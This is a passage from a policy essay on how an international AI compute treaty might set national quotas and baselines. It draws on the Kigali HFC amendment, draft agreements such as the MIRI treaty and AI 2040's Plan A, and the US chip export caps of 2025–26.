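Participants could inflate their baselines without building anything, by taking early delivery of chips they cannot yet power or keeping obsolete ones they would otherwise scrap. Nvidia alone held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, or about 30% of a recent quarter's sales. Counting only chips installed and running would make baselines harder to inflate, because the holder would also need a data centre and electricity.

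Averaging over several years is a common safeguard, but it works poorly for a quantity that grows this fast. In the A, B and C example, the last of the three annual counts makes up 62% of the three-year total. A chip added just before that count therefore raises the holder's share by 62% as much as it would under a single-year baseline. Averaging each participant's yearly *shares* would work better because every year would have equal weight. The same chip would have a third of its single-year effect, and the shares would be about 70%, 20% and 10%.

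### The HFC baselines

The best-documented test of future baselines comes from the ozone treaty. HFCs, which replaced CFCs, do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, so the parties amended the treaty in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016 to reduce them.

Governments had spent that summer arguing about baseline years and freeze dates for developing countries. UNEP's *Updated consolidation of the amendment proposals submitted by parties* (2016) records which ones each group wanted. The last column gives the years they eventually got.

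| Proposed by | Baseline years | Freeze | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| African, Pacific island and many Latin American states, with the EU and other rich countries | 2017–19 | 2021 | 2020–22 |
| China and Pakistan | 2019–25 | 2025–26 | China 2020–22, Pakistan 2024–26 |
| Malaysia, Indonesia, Brazil, Argentina, Cuba and English-speaking Caribbean states | 2021–23 | 2025 | 2020–22 |
| Gulf Cooperation Council | 2024–26 | 2028 | 2024–26 |
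| Iran | 2024–27 | 2029 | 2024–26 |
| India | 2028–30 | 2031 | 2024–26 |

(The baseline was to be an average of three consecutive years, so the longer ranges left the exact years open.)

The Gulf states got the dates they had asked for. India had proposed a baseline starting twelve years after the agreement, and settled for one starting eight years after it. Many African and island states wanted early dates, so not all developing countries wanted delay.

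The final formula adds two quantities, both in tonnes of CO₂ equivalent. One is average HFC use over three years. The other is a percentage of the country's baseline for HCFCs, an earlier substitute for CFCs that the treaty was already phasing out. UNEP's *Annex F* sets out the terms:

| | Industrialised countries | Article 5, Group 1 | Article 5, Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average HFC use in | 2011–13 | 2020–22 | 2024–26 |
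| Plus share of HCFC baseline | 15% | 65% | 65% |
| First limit | 10% cut in 2019 | Freeze in 2024 | Freeze in 2028 |
| Final limit | 85% cut in 2036 | 80% cut in 2045 | 85% cut in 2047 |

According to UNEP, Group 2 consists of India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council. All other developing countries, including China, are in Group 1. Russia, Belarus and three Central Asian states have a looser version of the industrialised countries' formula, which includes 25% of the HCFC baseline and requires smaller early cuts.

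The HCFC term gave countries room to switch from HCFCs to HFCs. It also limited how much they could inflate their baselines, because the years it was based on had already passed. A Group 2 country with average HFC use of 10 million tonnes and an HCFC baseline of 10 million gets a total of 16.5 million, of which it can influence only the 10 million from HFC use. Industrialised countries could not inflate their baselines, because their three baseline years had ended before the agreement.

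Group 2 countries still had a strong incentive to inflate their baselines. Three extra tonnes of HFCs during 2024–26 raise the three-year average, and so the baseline, by one tonne. Under the schedule of freezes and cuts, that one tonne permits about 16 extra tonnes in total between 2028 and 2046, and 0.15 tonnes a year after that. Storage makes inflating the baseline even cheaper, because the treaty counts a gas as consumed when a country imports it, so a company can buy HFCs in 2026 and sell them after the freeze.

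Reported totals alone cannot show whether anyone acted on this. HFC use was rising in hot countries anyway as more people bought air conditioners, and Group 1's baseline years coincided with the pandemic, which disrupted trade and construction. Group 2's period ends this month, and full data for 2026 won't be available until next year. According to a 2026 UNEP compliance report, 197 of 198 parties had reported data for 2024, but only 136 had done so for 2025. If imports peak in 2026 and drop sharply in 2027, stockpiling will be the likely explanation. For now, the bargaining over dates is much better documented than any inflation of baselines that followed. The closest precedent is India's expansion of its CFC factories before its 1995–97 baseline, though India was aiming at export markets as well as a larger quota.

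Delaying the baseline also mattered far less for HFCs than it would for compute. UNEP projected that, without the amendment, HFC emissions would rise from 1.45 billion tonnes of CO₂ equivalent in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050, which is growth of about 3.7% a year. At that rate, the four years between the two groups' baselines add roughly 15%. If AI compute grew 2.5 times a year, it would grow 39-fold in four years. Parties to a compute treaty could hardly copy Kigali in setting different groups' baselines several years apart, because the group with the later date might overtake everyone else before its baseline period ended.

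### When chips wear out

Companies replace AI chips every few years, because the chips fail or because newer ones do much more work for the same electricity. The timing varies with demand. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave retired about half of its 2022 chips during 2023 but will retire none in 2026, since customers still want the older chips. A treaty that lasts longer than one generation of chips must therefore specify whether a quota is tied to particular chips or to their holder.

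If the quota is attached to individual chips, it ends when they are scrapped. The parties register every existing chip, and nobody may replace one that is scrapped. After two years, 25% of A's chips are more than two years old, compared with 11% of B's and 6% of C's. When those chips retire, the shares of A, B and C move from 60/25/15 to 55/28/17, and when the next year's chips retire, they move to 52/29/19. Incumbents gradually lose their lead, but the total also falls towards zero, so this rule would slowly phase out AI compute. Owners would keep chips running long after they would normally replace them, and states might buy second-hand chips abroad for the permits attached to them.

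If the quota belongs to the state that holds it, that state can scrap old chips and install new ones up to the same limit. The ozone treaty worked this way, setting limits for states regardless of which factories they kept open. The baseline year then determines shares for as long as the compute treaty lasts, so A would still have its 60% when it no longer owned any chips from the original count.

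Holder quotas also make the choice of unit more important. Nvidia's B200 has about 2.5 times the performance of an H100, so a state that replaces its H100s one for one under a limit on chip numbers gets 2.5 times the compute. A limit on electric power leaves a smaller loophole. By Epoch AI's figures for power per chip, which include the surrounding equipment, a megawatt runs about 680 H100s or 480 B200s. Those B200s equal about 1,200 H100s, a gain of 77%. Only a limit in H100-equivalents would require the state to retire 2.5 H100s for each B200 it installs.

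An agreement could combine the two approaches. Holders might replace a retiring chip with new chips worth, say, 80% of its H100-equivalents, and the other 20% would return to a common pool that the parties divide by some other rule. The baseline year would then matter a lot at first and less with each generation of chips. If every chip were replaced after four years, a holder would keep 64% of its original quota after eight years and 51% after twelve, plus whatever it received from the pool.

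## Which draft AI agreements contain a quota

Most published drafts of an AI agreement need no baseline because they set a *uniform threshold*, a limit on the size of a single training run or chip cluster that is the same for everyone. For example, a ban on training any model with more than 10^24 operations applies equally to a company with 1,000 chips and one with 100,000, regardless of what either owned in earlier years. A national quota instead limits a country's total compute, so the parties have to agree on how large each total may be.

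A uniform threshold still affects companies differently. A company with a thousand H100s running at half their peak speed can perform 10^24 8-bit operations in about 12 days, so it can train models right up to the limit. A company with a hundred times as many chips can train a hundred such models in the same time, but it is not allowed to combine its chips to train a bigger one. It loses the main advantage of a very large cluster but keeps the chips and the income from running models for customers.

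### Limits in four drafts

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI compute internationally and finds numerical limits in four. The four are *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025); *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025); and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025).

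| Proposal | Largest training run (operations) | Runs needing a licence or monitoring | Largest cluster (H100-equivalents) | Clusters needing a licence or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 | above 10^22 | no limit | above 16 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given | no limit | none given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | above 10^25 | 10,000 | above 100 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | above 10^25 | 100,000 | above 1,000 |

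(Two of the proposals state cluster limits in operations per second. The table converts them at 10^15 per H100, roughly its speed with 16-bit numbers.)

The largest permitted training runs differ by a factor of 1,000, but none of the limits varies by country or depends on past holdings. Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, exceeds both cluster limits, but its owner could keep every chip by dividing it into separate clusters.

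Koopmanschap and Barten were studying verification, so their tables could easily omit a rule for dividing compute between countries even if a draft contained one. The only limit on a total that they list is a cap on chip production, which only Al Ramiah and colleagues and the MIRI draft include.

*An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a uniform threshold rather than a quota, despite the word "cap" in its title. It would ban AI systems trained with more than an agreed amount of computation, but would not limit the total used across all systems.

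Uniform thresholds become harder to enforce over time. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a threshold meant to hold ability constant would have to fall to a ninth of its level in two years, and the clusters able to break it would become smaller and harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, while 100 fit in a shipping container without conspicuous cooling equipment. This is one reason to limit the total number of chips as well, which again raises the question of how to divide that total.

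### Existing models and chips under the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI much better than humans at every mental task, until people know how to do it safely. Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 operations. It also bans further training above 10^23 on models that existed before the agreement. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so a university in India would need the consent of both governments. Runs below 10^22 need no permission.

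Leading models had already passed the upper limit in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale without a special exemption, for example for medical technology. A company that already had such a model would keep a product that latecomers could not legally match, although they could use older published models. The draft therefore grandfathers trained models but sets no compute quota.

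It also leaves existing chips with their owners. Article V requires every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored site within 120 days. Large data centres can stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger site and use them remotely. Operators must switch chips off whenever inspectors cannot verify what the chips are doing, so owners are not guaranteed the use of their chips.

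Each party would have to submit a register of its clusters, listing the location, type and quantity of the chips and any serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues intend the register for monitoring, but it would supply most of the data for a baseline. It would best suit a baseline by host country, because it records where chips are but need not name their owners or users. A state could inflate its total somewhat by keeping broken chips, which count as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

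### New chips and factories

Article VI presumes approval for sales of AI chips between parties but requires every member of the Executive Council to consent to sales of chip-making equipment. The council starts with only the United States and China, so either could stop any country, including the other, from equipping a new chip factory. Scher and colleagues treat equipment more strictly because chips last a few years but a factory can produce new ones for many more. They worry that a state might join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. Countries outside the agreement would normally get neither chips nor equipment.

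The Council may also limit the world's annual production of AI chips, leaving room for replacements and "modest expansion for approved applications". Article VI has no rule for dividing that output among buyers. Suppose the Council allows just enough production to replace worn-out chips, and every chip lasts four years. After four years, all the chips in use will have been bought since the limit began, so each country's share of the stock will equal its share of purchases over that period. If purchases followed the pattern of the first half of 2026, the American share of the stock would rise from 72% to 78%.

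Incumbents would keep their chips but have no guaranteed share of future ones. A latecomer with enough money could increase its share, which a grandfathered quota would prevent. Few latecomers could outbid the largest American companies, so the result might resemble a grandfathered quota for a long time.

The rules for chip factories come closer to grandfathering. Countries that already have factories may keep producing chips under inspection, while a country without them needs permission from both the United States and China to start.

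The Council's membership gives incumbents a further advantage. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave the Council 15 seats, one for each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for states elected by region. Most decisions needed a simple majority, and a conference with one vote per country set overall policy. The November 2025 version drops the conference and gives both founding members a veto. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects where AI power lies and that a small council can act faster. The Council can admit other states later. Until it does, either of the two founders, the countries with the most compute, could block any rule for sharing out production that reduced its own share.

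### National caps in Plan A

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, sets national caps. Its "Plan A" is a year-by-year story of what the group thinks governments should do. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Plan A's first steps resemble those in the MIRI draft. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the plan, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace an estimated 98.5% of existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. But Plan A lets companies train more capable models, up to a ceiling that rises at the same rate in both countries until the mid-2030s, when AI reaches the level of top human experts and development pauses.

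Plan A also lets the participating countries' compute and robot production grow, but no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the United States has a cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents and 80 million robots. Companies need permits to add more, and a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. At that price, permits for the full American robot cap would be worth $16 trillion, so even a small change in a country's share would be worth a lot.

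Fourfold growth is faster than the recent pace. If the world's compute continued to grow 2.5 times a year from about 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, and the United States kept a 72% share, the United States would have 5 billion in the spring of 2032. At 2.2 times a year, it would get there in early 2033. The cap for 2032 is close to what the United States would have on present trends. The cap limits growth in the story because AI and robots have made it possible to build chips much faster.

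The 80,000 Hours interview with the plan's co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, summarises the limit as one doubling a year. That figure seems to refer to growth of the whole economy, which is about 85% a year in the story.

Kokotajlo treats the division of compute between countries as negotiable. Under Plan A, AI companies publish their research methods, so the United States gives up its lead in algorithms. In return, the deal "locks in a bit of a compute advantage over China". He says the authors have no strong opinion on the final terms, and that negotiators could add or remove concessions until both sides accept. Grandfathering here compensates the United States for sharing research and doesn't rest on a claim that past use creates a right to future use.

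Astral Codex Ten calls the deal an "enforced tie" that China might welcome because it is currently behind. The tie is in how capable each side's best models are allowed to be, but with more chips, the United States could still run more copies of them.

### What a percentage limit does over time

If A starts with 80 units of compute and B with 20, and both grow fourfold every year, their holdings develop as follows:

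| Years | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| 1 | 320 | 80 | 240 |
| 2 | 1,280 | 320 | 960 |
| 3 | 5,120 | 1,280 | 3,840 |

B has 20% of the total throughout, while the gap grows as fast as the holdings:

gap after *t* years = starting gap × 4^*t*

The starting year therefore works as a baseline even if the agreement never calls it one. If the two countries instead split each year's new compute equally, with the same world total, the gap between them would stay at 60 units and B would have 48% after two years. When the total grows this fast, the rule for new compute soon matters far more than the rule for existing chips.

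The agreement would also have to specify whether each year's limit is four times the previous *limit* or four times the previous *holding*. Suppose an electricity shortage means B can only double its holding in the first year, to 40 units. If its next limit is four times its previous limit, it may build up to 320 units in the second year. If its next limit is four times its previous holding, it may build up to only 160, and one slow year has permanently halved its limit. The second version also gives every participant a reason to build as much as it can each year, whether or not it needs the chips.

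A growth limit can protect the smaller participant too. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy growing 150% a year and a Chinese one growing 100%. If they start equal, the American economy is nine times as large after ten years. A common limit of 100% would keep them equal. Whether a latecomer gains or loses from such a limit therefore depends on who would grow faster without it. China's share of world compute has fallen since 2021, so if that trend continues, the limit might restrain the United States more.

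### Present holdings or population

One reviewer of Plan A expected national caps on robots to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because neither current robot numbers nor population gives a division both countries would readily accept. The same problem arises for compute, with the countries' positions reversed.

With the American cap at 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032, a Chinese cap in proportion to present holdings (10 for China to 72 for the United States) would be about 0.7 billion. The gap of 4.3 billion would be more than 200 times the whole world's compute at the end of 2025. If the caps were in proportion to population, China would get about 20 billion, because it has roughly four times as many people. China's cap differs by a factor of almost 30 between the two rules, and each rule gives one country a result that the other could hardly accept.

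Kokotajlo's phrase "a bit of" an advantage suggests a ratio much smaller than seven to one. If every country's compute grew from present holdings at the same rate, the ratio would not change. To narrow it, China would need a starting cap above its actual holdings or a period of faster permitted growth.

China has more robots than the United States, so a quota based on present numbers would favour China, and the reviewer expected the United States to object. The reviewer thought that a quota based on population would reduce China's lead. This implies that China now has more than four times as many robots as the United States, because a division by population would still give the United States only about one robot for every four in China. Negotiators would also have to define a robot and choose a unit that can measure both factory arms and humanoid machines.

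Dividing both chips and robots by present numbers would at least be consistent. The United States would keep its lead in chips and China its lead in robots, and neither could easily object to a rule it also relied on. But the two leads may not be equally valuable, and their relative value would change as AI improved. The reviewer suggested leaving robots out of the main deal and adding them a year or two later. That would simplify the first agreement, but it would also remove China's best source of leverage while the parties were dividing compute.

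### The baseline if the deal fails

Plan A also has a less obvious baseline, which applies if the agreement collapses. The parties would then destroy the compute built since the agreement began, so that nobody could use it to race towards superintelligence. This would return each country to roughly its 2029 holdings. According to the plan, as quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the United States has a significant advantage in compute that year. A collapse would therefore restore the American lead, whatever caps the parties had since agreed.

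This could strengthen the American position in any later argument over caps. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critical essay, suggests China could have an advantage too. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than the American economy did, China might lose less when both countries lost their new data centres, and it could use the threat of that loss to get what it wanted.

Under Plan A, China builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its in Mongolia, so that each country's rival could seize and destroy them without a war. The plan's national caps therefore have to count compute by owner rather than location. If American compute grew fourfold a year and all new sites were in Mongolia, 98% of it would be there after three years. A rule that assigned quota by host country would then give most of the American quota to Mongolia.

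*AI 2040 is it actually a deal* also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes between governments. In one episode, a training method is banned because most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. The 1987 ozone treaty did this formally, weighting votes by consumption. Plan A has no formula for the weights, so a latecomer could not work out in advance how much say it would have when the caps were revised. Kokotajlo replied that even a loosely structured agreement would be better than none, and that he would welcome a more specific proposal.

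Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that even with inspections, governments would have to trust what others declared as their baseline compute. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million chips worldwide have no known owner. That is about 5% of the total, too little to affect the American share much. But if all of them were in China, they could raise the country's estimated holdings by about half.

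### What other countries receive

Plan A says much less about the rest of the world. Astral Codex Ten describes other governments as observers with almost no vote, who follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the AI models and a share of the wealth AI produces. The essay calls this a "nice gesture" that is not strictly necessary, since no other country could do much with AI alone. Canada and Mongolia also receive payments and jobs for hosting data centres.

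Kokotajlo gives other countries a larger role. He expects the agreement to need every state with a significant AI programme or part of the chip supply chain, and says the United States and China would consult them from the start. He admits that the authors "handwave" how much power each would end up with. The difference matters most to countries like India, which might want to build their own compute. Access to American or Chinese models would let them use AI, but without a quota they could not decide how much to run or on what terms.

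The plan may eventually need limits on ordinary computers as well. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that if production of consumer hardware were heading for about twice its current level, the options would be tradable permits or a redesign that made the chips useless for training AI. That level is a baseline for the world total, and dividing it among countries would require another agreement on national shares.

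### From drafts to negotiations

The numerical limits in these drafts come from researchers and advocacy groups. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. 80,000 Hours reports that Plan A's authors give their plan or something like it a 5–20% chance.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. The form of that regulation could affect a later baseline. One option he supports would require companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and leave 20% for research. This rule would not change American chip holdings or any baseline calculated from them.

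A limit on building data centres would have a different effect. If American compute grew by half in a year while China's grew 2.5 times, the American lead would fall from about seven to one to about four to one. A baseline set at the end of that year would make the smaller lead permanent. Similarly, the United States got no credit under the 1986 baseline for its early ban on CFC spray cans.

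## Chip export caps set by the United States in 2025 and 2026

Two American export rules are the closest any government has come to writing national compute quotas. The January 2025 AI Diffusion Framework capped the AI chips that most countries could import. A January 2026 rule limited sales of some chips to China based on sales of the same chips in the United States. In both cases the United States set limits for other countries without needing their agreement or limiting its own total. The rules applied only to new exports, so no country had to give up chips it already had.

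The United States can cap exports of the chips even though TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, because American export law also covers foreign-made chips if their makers use certain American technology, software or equipment. The framework applied this rule to such chips whatever their destination.

### Three groups of countries

The framework's legal text is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). The Bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* counts 18 exempt allies and about 120 capped countries:

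| Group | Examples | Limit on new chips |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | Britain, Germany, Japan, Taiwan | None on the country's total |
| Middle | India, Poland, Switzerland, UAE | The same fixed amount for each country |
| Barred | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | The Bureau would normally refuse a licence |

The Bureau measured chips by *total processing performance* (TPP), which weights them in much the same way as H100-equivalents:

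TPP = peak operations per second (in trillions) × length of the numbers in bits

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Each middle-group country could import chips totalling 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The Bureau would normally approve licences until a country reached that total and refuse them afterwards.

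Chips exported before 2025 did not count towards the cap. A country that already had 30,000 H100s could reach 80,000, while one that had none could reach only 50,000. This protected existing holdings, but every middle-group country had the same cap on new chips, whatever its holdings or size. The cap allowed one H100 for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 11 in Malta.

### What one country could import by 2027

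A middle-group country could get more than 50,000 H100s in several ways. If its government negotiated assurances with the United States, its cap could rise by up to 100%. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year, needed no licence and so did not count toward the cap.

Companies could also apply to become "validated end users", which required them to meet American rules on security, ownership and reporting. A company with national approval in a country had its own limit there, separate from the country's cap. This limit rose from 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. A company based in a favoured country could instead apply for universal approval, which let it place up to 7% of all its AI compute in any one country outside the favoured group.

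Suppose a middle-group country used the main routes to the full, and one of the foreign companies was an American one with five million H100-equivalents, about what Google had at the end of 2025:

| Route | Maximum (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| Basic country cap | 50,000 |
| Increase for government assurances | 50,000 |
| One company with national approval, 2027 limit | 320,000 |
| 7% of the American company's compute | 350,000 |
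| Total | 770,000 |

The basic cap would have limited a country to a sixth of the compute in Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. With the other routes, the country could have hosted two and a half times the compute in Colossus 1, but nearly half of that would have belonged to the American company.

The limit for nationally approved companies also tripled over the first year and grew by a factor of 2.7 over the second, close to the growth of world compute, while the country cap stayed flat. World compute was about 6.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and would be about 137 million at the end of 2027 on present trends. A cap of 50,000 would therefore fall from 0.75% of the world total to 0.04%. The basic caps of all 120 countries together would have allowed 6 million H100-equivalents, about 4% of the world total in 2027.

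### Percentages of a company's compute

Companies with universal approval could also place no more than 25% of their AI compute outside the favoured countries, and the American ones had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

For example, an American company with 100 units of compute had to keep at least 50 at home. It could put the other 50 abroad, including up to 25 in middle-group countries, but no more than 7 in any one of those countries. To use the full 25, it would have to build in at least four of them.

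The Bureau would apply these percentages to whatever the company owned on each reporting date, with no baseline year, so a company that doubled its compute could double the amount in each country. If Google's total grew 2.5 times a year from five million H100-equivalents, its 7% limit would reach about 2.2 million by the end of 2027, more than 40 times the basic country cap. A middle-group government that wanted more compute on its territory would therefore have done best to attract American cloud companies, which would have kept ownership of the chips.

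Harithas (2025) points out in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that the rule controlled where chips could go and under what security conditions, as well as who could import them and how many. For example, approved companies needed permission to train the most advanced closed models in a middle-group country. As a result, 50,000 H100s were worth less to a middle-group country than to a favoured one.

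### Objections and repeal

The favoured group included ten of the European Union's 27 members. On the day the rule came out, the European Commission objected to its restrictions on some member states and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The Polish government also protested.

The split would also have been awkward to administer. Goods move between EU members without customs checks, so chips could travel from Germany to Poland much more easily than to India. The rule covered companies by headquarters as well as location, but the Bureau planned to add up licences by destination, so it was unclear whether a Polish company's data centre in Berlin would count against Poland's quota.

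Nvidia called the framework misguided and said it would weaken American competitiveness without improving security. The company had an obvious interest in selling more chips, but an export cap does give capped countries a reason to look for other suppliers. A treaty covering every chip maker would avoid that problem.

The framework lasted four months. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework, saying that the rules burdened American companies, held back innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, a law firm's summary, the Bureau told its officials not to enforce the requirements due to take effect on 15 May. The Bureau promised a formal notice of repeal and a replacement rule. The caps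 never came into force, so nobody learned how a country would behave as it approached its limit.

### Half of American sales

The second rule concerned China, which had been in the barred group. In December 2025 President Trump decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. The H200 performs as many operations per second as an H100 but has more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026, sets the conditions.

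The rule replaced the usual refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000, about 1.3 times that of an H100, and limited memory speed. This covered the H200 and AMD's MI325X but excluded Nvidia's newer B200. The seller had to show that exports would not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples from each shipment.

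There was also a limit on volume, which applied to each product separately:

maximum exported to China and Macau to date = 50% × amount shipped for use in the United States to date

Both amounts are measured in TPP and counted from the day the product first went on sale to American customers. The baseline is sales to those customers, so the ceiling for China rises as they buy more. If American customers have bought a million H200s, China may receive up to 500,000. If they buy another 400,000, the ceiling rises to 700,000.

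China cannot inflate its baseline in the usual way, by buying or building more chips, because this ceiling depends on American sales. Every two extra chips the seller supplies to American customers allow one more sale to China, so Nvidia might, for instance, discount H200s in the United States to make room for exports. A chip designed only for China would have a ceiling of zero because it would have no American sales. The product also had to be on sale in the United States already when the rule came out.

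The rule covered only older products, so the ceiling for the H200 stops rising once American buyers move on to newer chips, however much compute the United States adds. A quota of half the total American compute would have been generous, at more than three times what China had. At the end of 2025, the United States had about 14.4 million H100-equivalents and China had about 2 million, including smuggled chips.

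Introl, a data-centre services company, estimates in its post *BIS Reverses Course* that China could buy about 900,000 H200-equivalents under the rule, twice what Chinese factories could make in 2026. These chips would have increased China's compute by nearly half, but they would have equalled only about 3.5% of the compute the United States is on course to add in 2026, if the world adds 33 million H100-equivalents and 78% of them go to the United States. Introl's figure implies that American customers had bought about 1.8 million of the eligible chips.

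Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued in the Bureau's announcement that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry. According to the rule, the conditions should also keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Even sales up to the ceiling would have left the United States far ahead.

### Chips licensed and shipped

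Nvidia and AMD asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and the Bureau approved more than 879,000, about a quarter, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). If all the requests fell under the January rule, approving them would have required sales of at least 6.8 million of the same products in the United States. That is nearly half of all the compute the United States had at the end of 2025. The approved number is close to Introl's estimate of the ceiling, although this may be a coincidence.

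Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China also had its own controls, and James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that Beijing had approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. James understood the American licences to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which it had to keep outside mainland China. Under a host-country rule, the chips kept abroad would not count towards China's baseline.

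Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, as the Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, or 9% of the number approved. They would add about 4% to China's compute.

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped these shipments and expected no more such sales in its next forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The announcement came a week after Jensen Huang, who had arranged the sales with Trump, resigned as chief executive. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) notes that it also came a day after the United States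 issued new export rules. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the halt has raised doubts about the whole licensing arrangement. At the end of 2026, Nvidia is not supplying the several hundred thousand chips that China has permission to buy.

### Counting and keeping a quota

The gap between licences and deliveries would matter in any treaty. The 2025 framework defined a country's allocation as its installed chips, but the Bureau planned to track it by adding up licences. If it had counted China's chips that way in 2026, it would have recorded about eleven times as many as Nvidia sold in the third quarter. The framework required a purchase order with each application to limit speculative ones, but the order could be conditional on getting the licence.

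The framework collected better data on approved companies, which had to report twice a year on the chips in each data centre, including any delivered but not yet installed. They could subtract chips that had broken or been sold. A company applying for national approval also had to explain how it would verify that its chips had stayed in the country. One suggested method was to time signals between the chips and nearby secure servers, since a long delay would be a sign that the chips had moved. Like the chip register in the MIRI draft, the twice-yearly reports could supply the data for a baseline.

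Other governments would need access to those reports. The export licence figures became public only because the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, used a legal power to release them. The documents also listed proposed sales through possible smuggling fronts and approvals for Alibaba and Tencent, which the US Department of War has designated as Chinese military companies. Without such disclosures, China could not verify American sales of the H200 and so could not work out its own ceiling.

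Even a precise ceiling left the Bureau a lot of discretion, because meeting the conditions only qualified an application for review. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. A different official could just as easily have slowed approvals. The 2025 country caps were more predictable, since the Bureau would normally approve licences up to a published number, but the United States alone would have decided what happened after 2027.

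Both rules were quick to adopt and easy to abandon because neither needed another government's consent. The 2025 caps faced opposition abroad from those who wanted more chips, and at home from companies that wanted to sell them. Those companies would probably fight harder against a treaty that also capped American compute, because it would restrict their largest market too. But a new administration would find it harder to drop the American limit if other states had accepted their own limits in exchange.

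The H200 sales also complicate any future baseline for China. The US government limited what China could buy, the Chinese government restricted what its companies could import, and Nvidia stopped shipping chips it had permission to sell. US export controls therefore explain only part of China's low holdings, and negotiators would struggle to work out how large that part is.

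## Arguments for giving incumbents larger quotas

A treaty that capped every country's compute would have to give latecomers some reason to accept larger quotas for incumbents. Philosophers have looked for such a reason in the debate over greenhouse gases, where the same problem is whether the countries that emitted most should keep the largest shares of what the world can safely emit. Most of them think not. Simon Caney, a political philosopher, wrote in 2009 that he knew of no colleague who defended grandfathering. Kamminga (2020), in *The Intrinsic Justifiability of Grandfathering in Climate Politics*, quotes Caney's two objections, that grandfathering would keep poor countries poor and that it would reward the countries that caused the problem.

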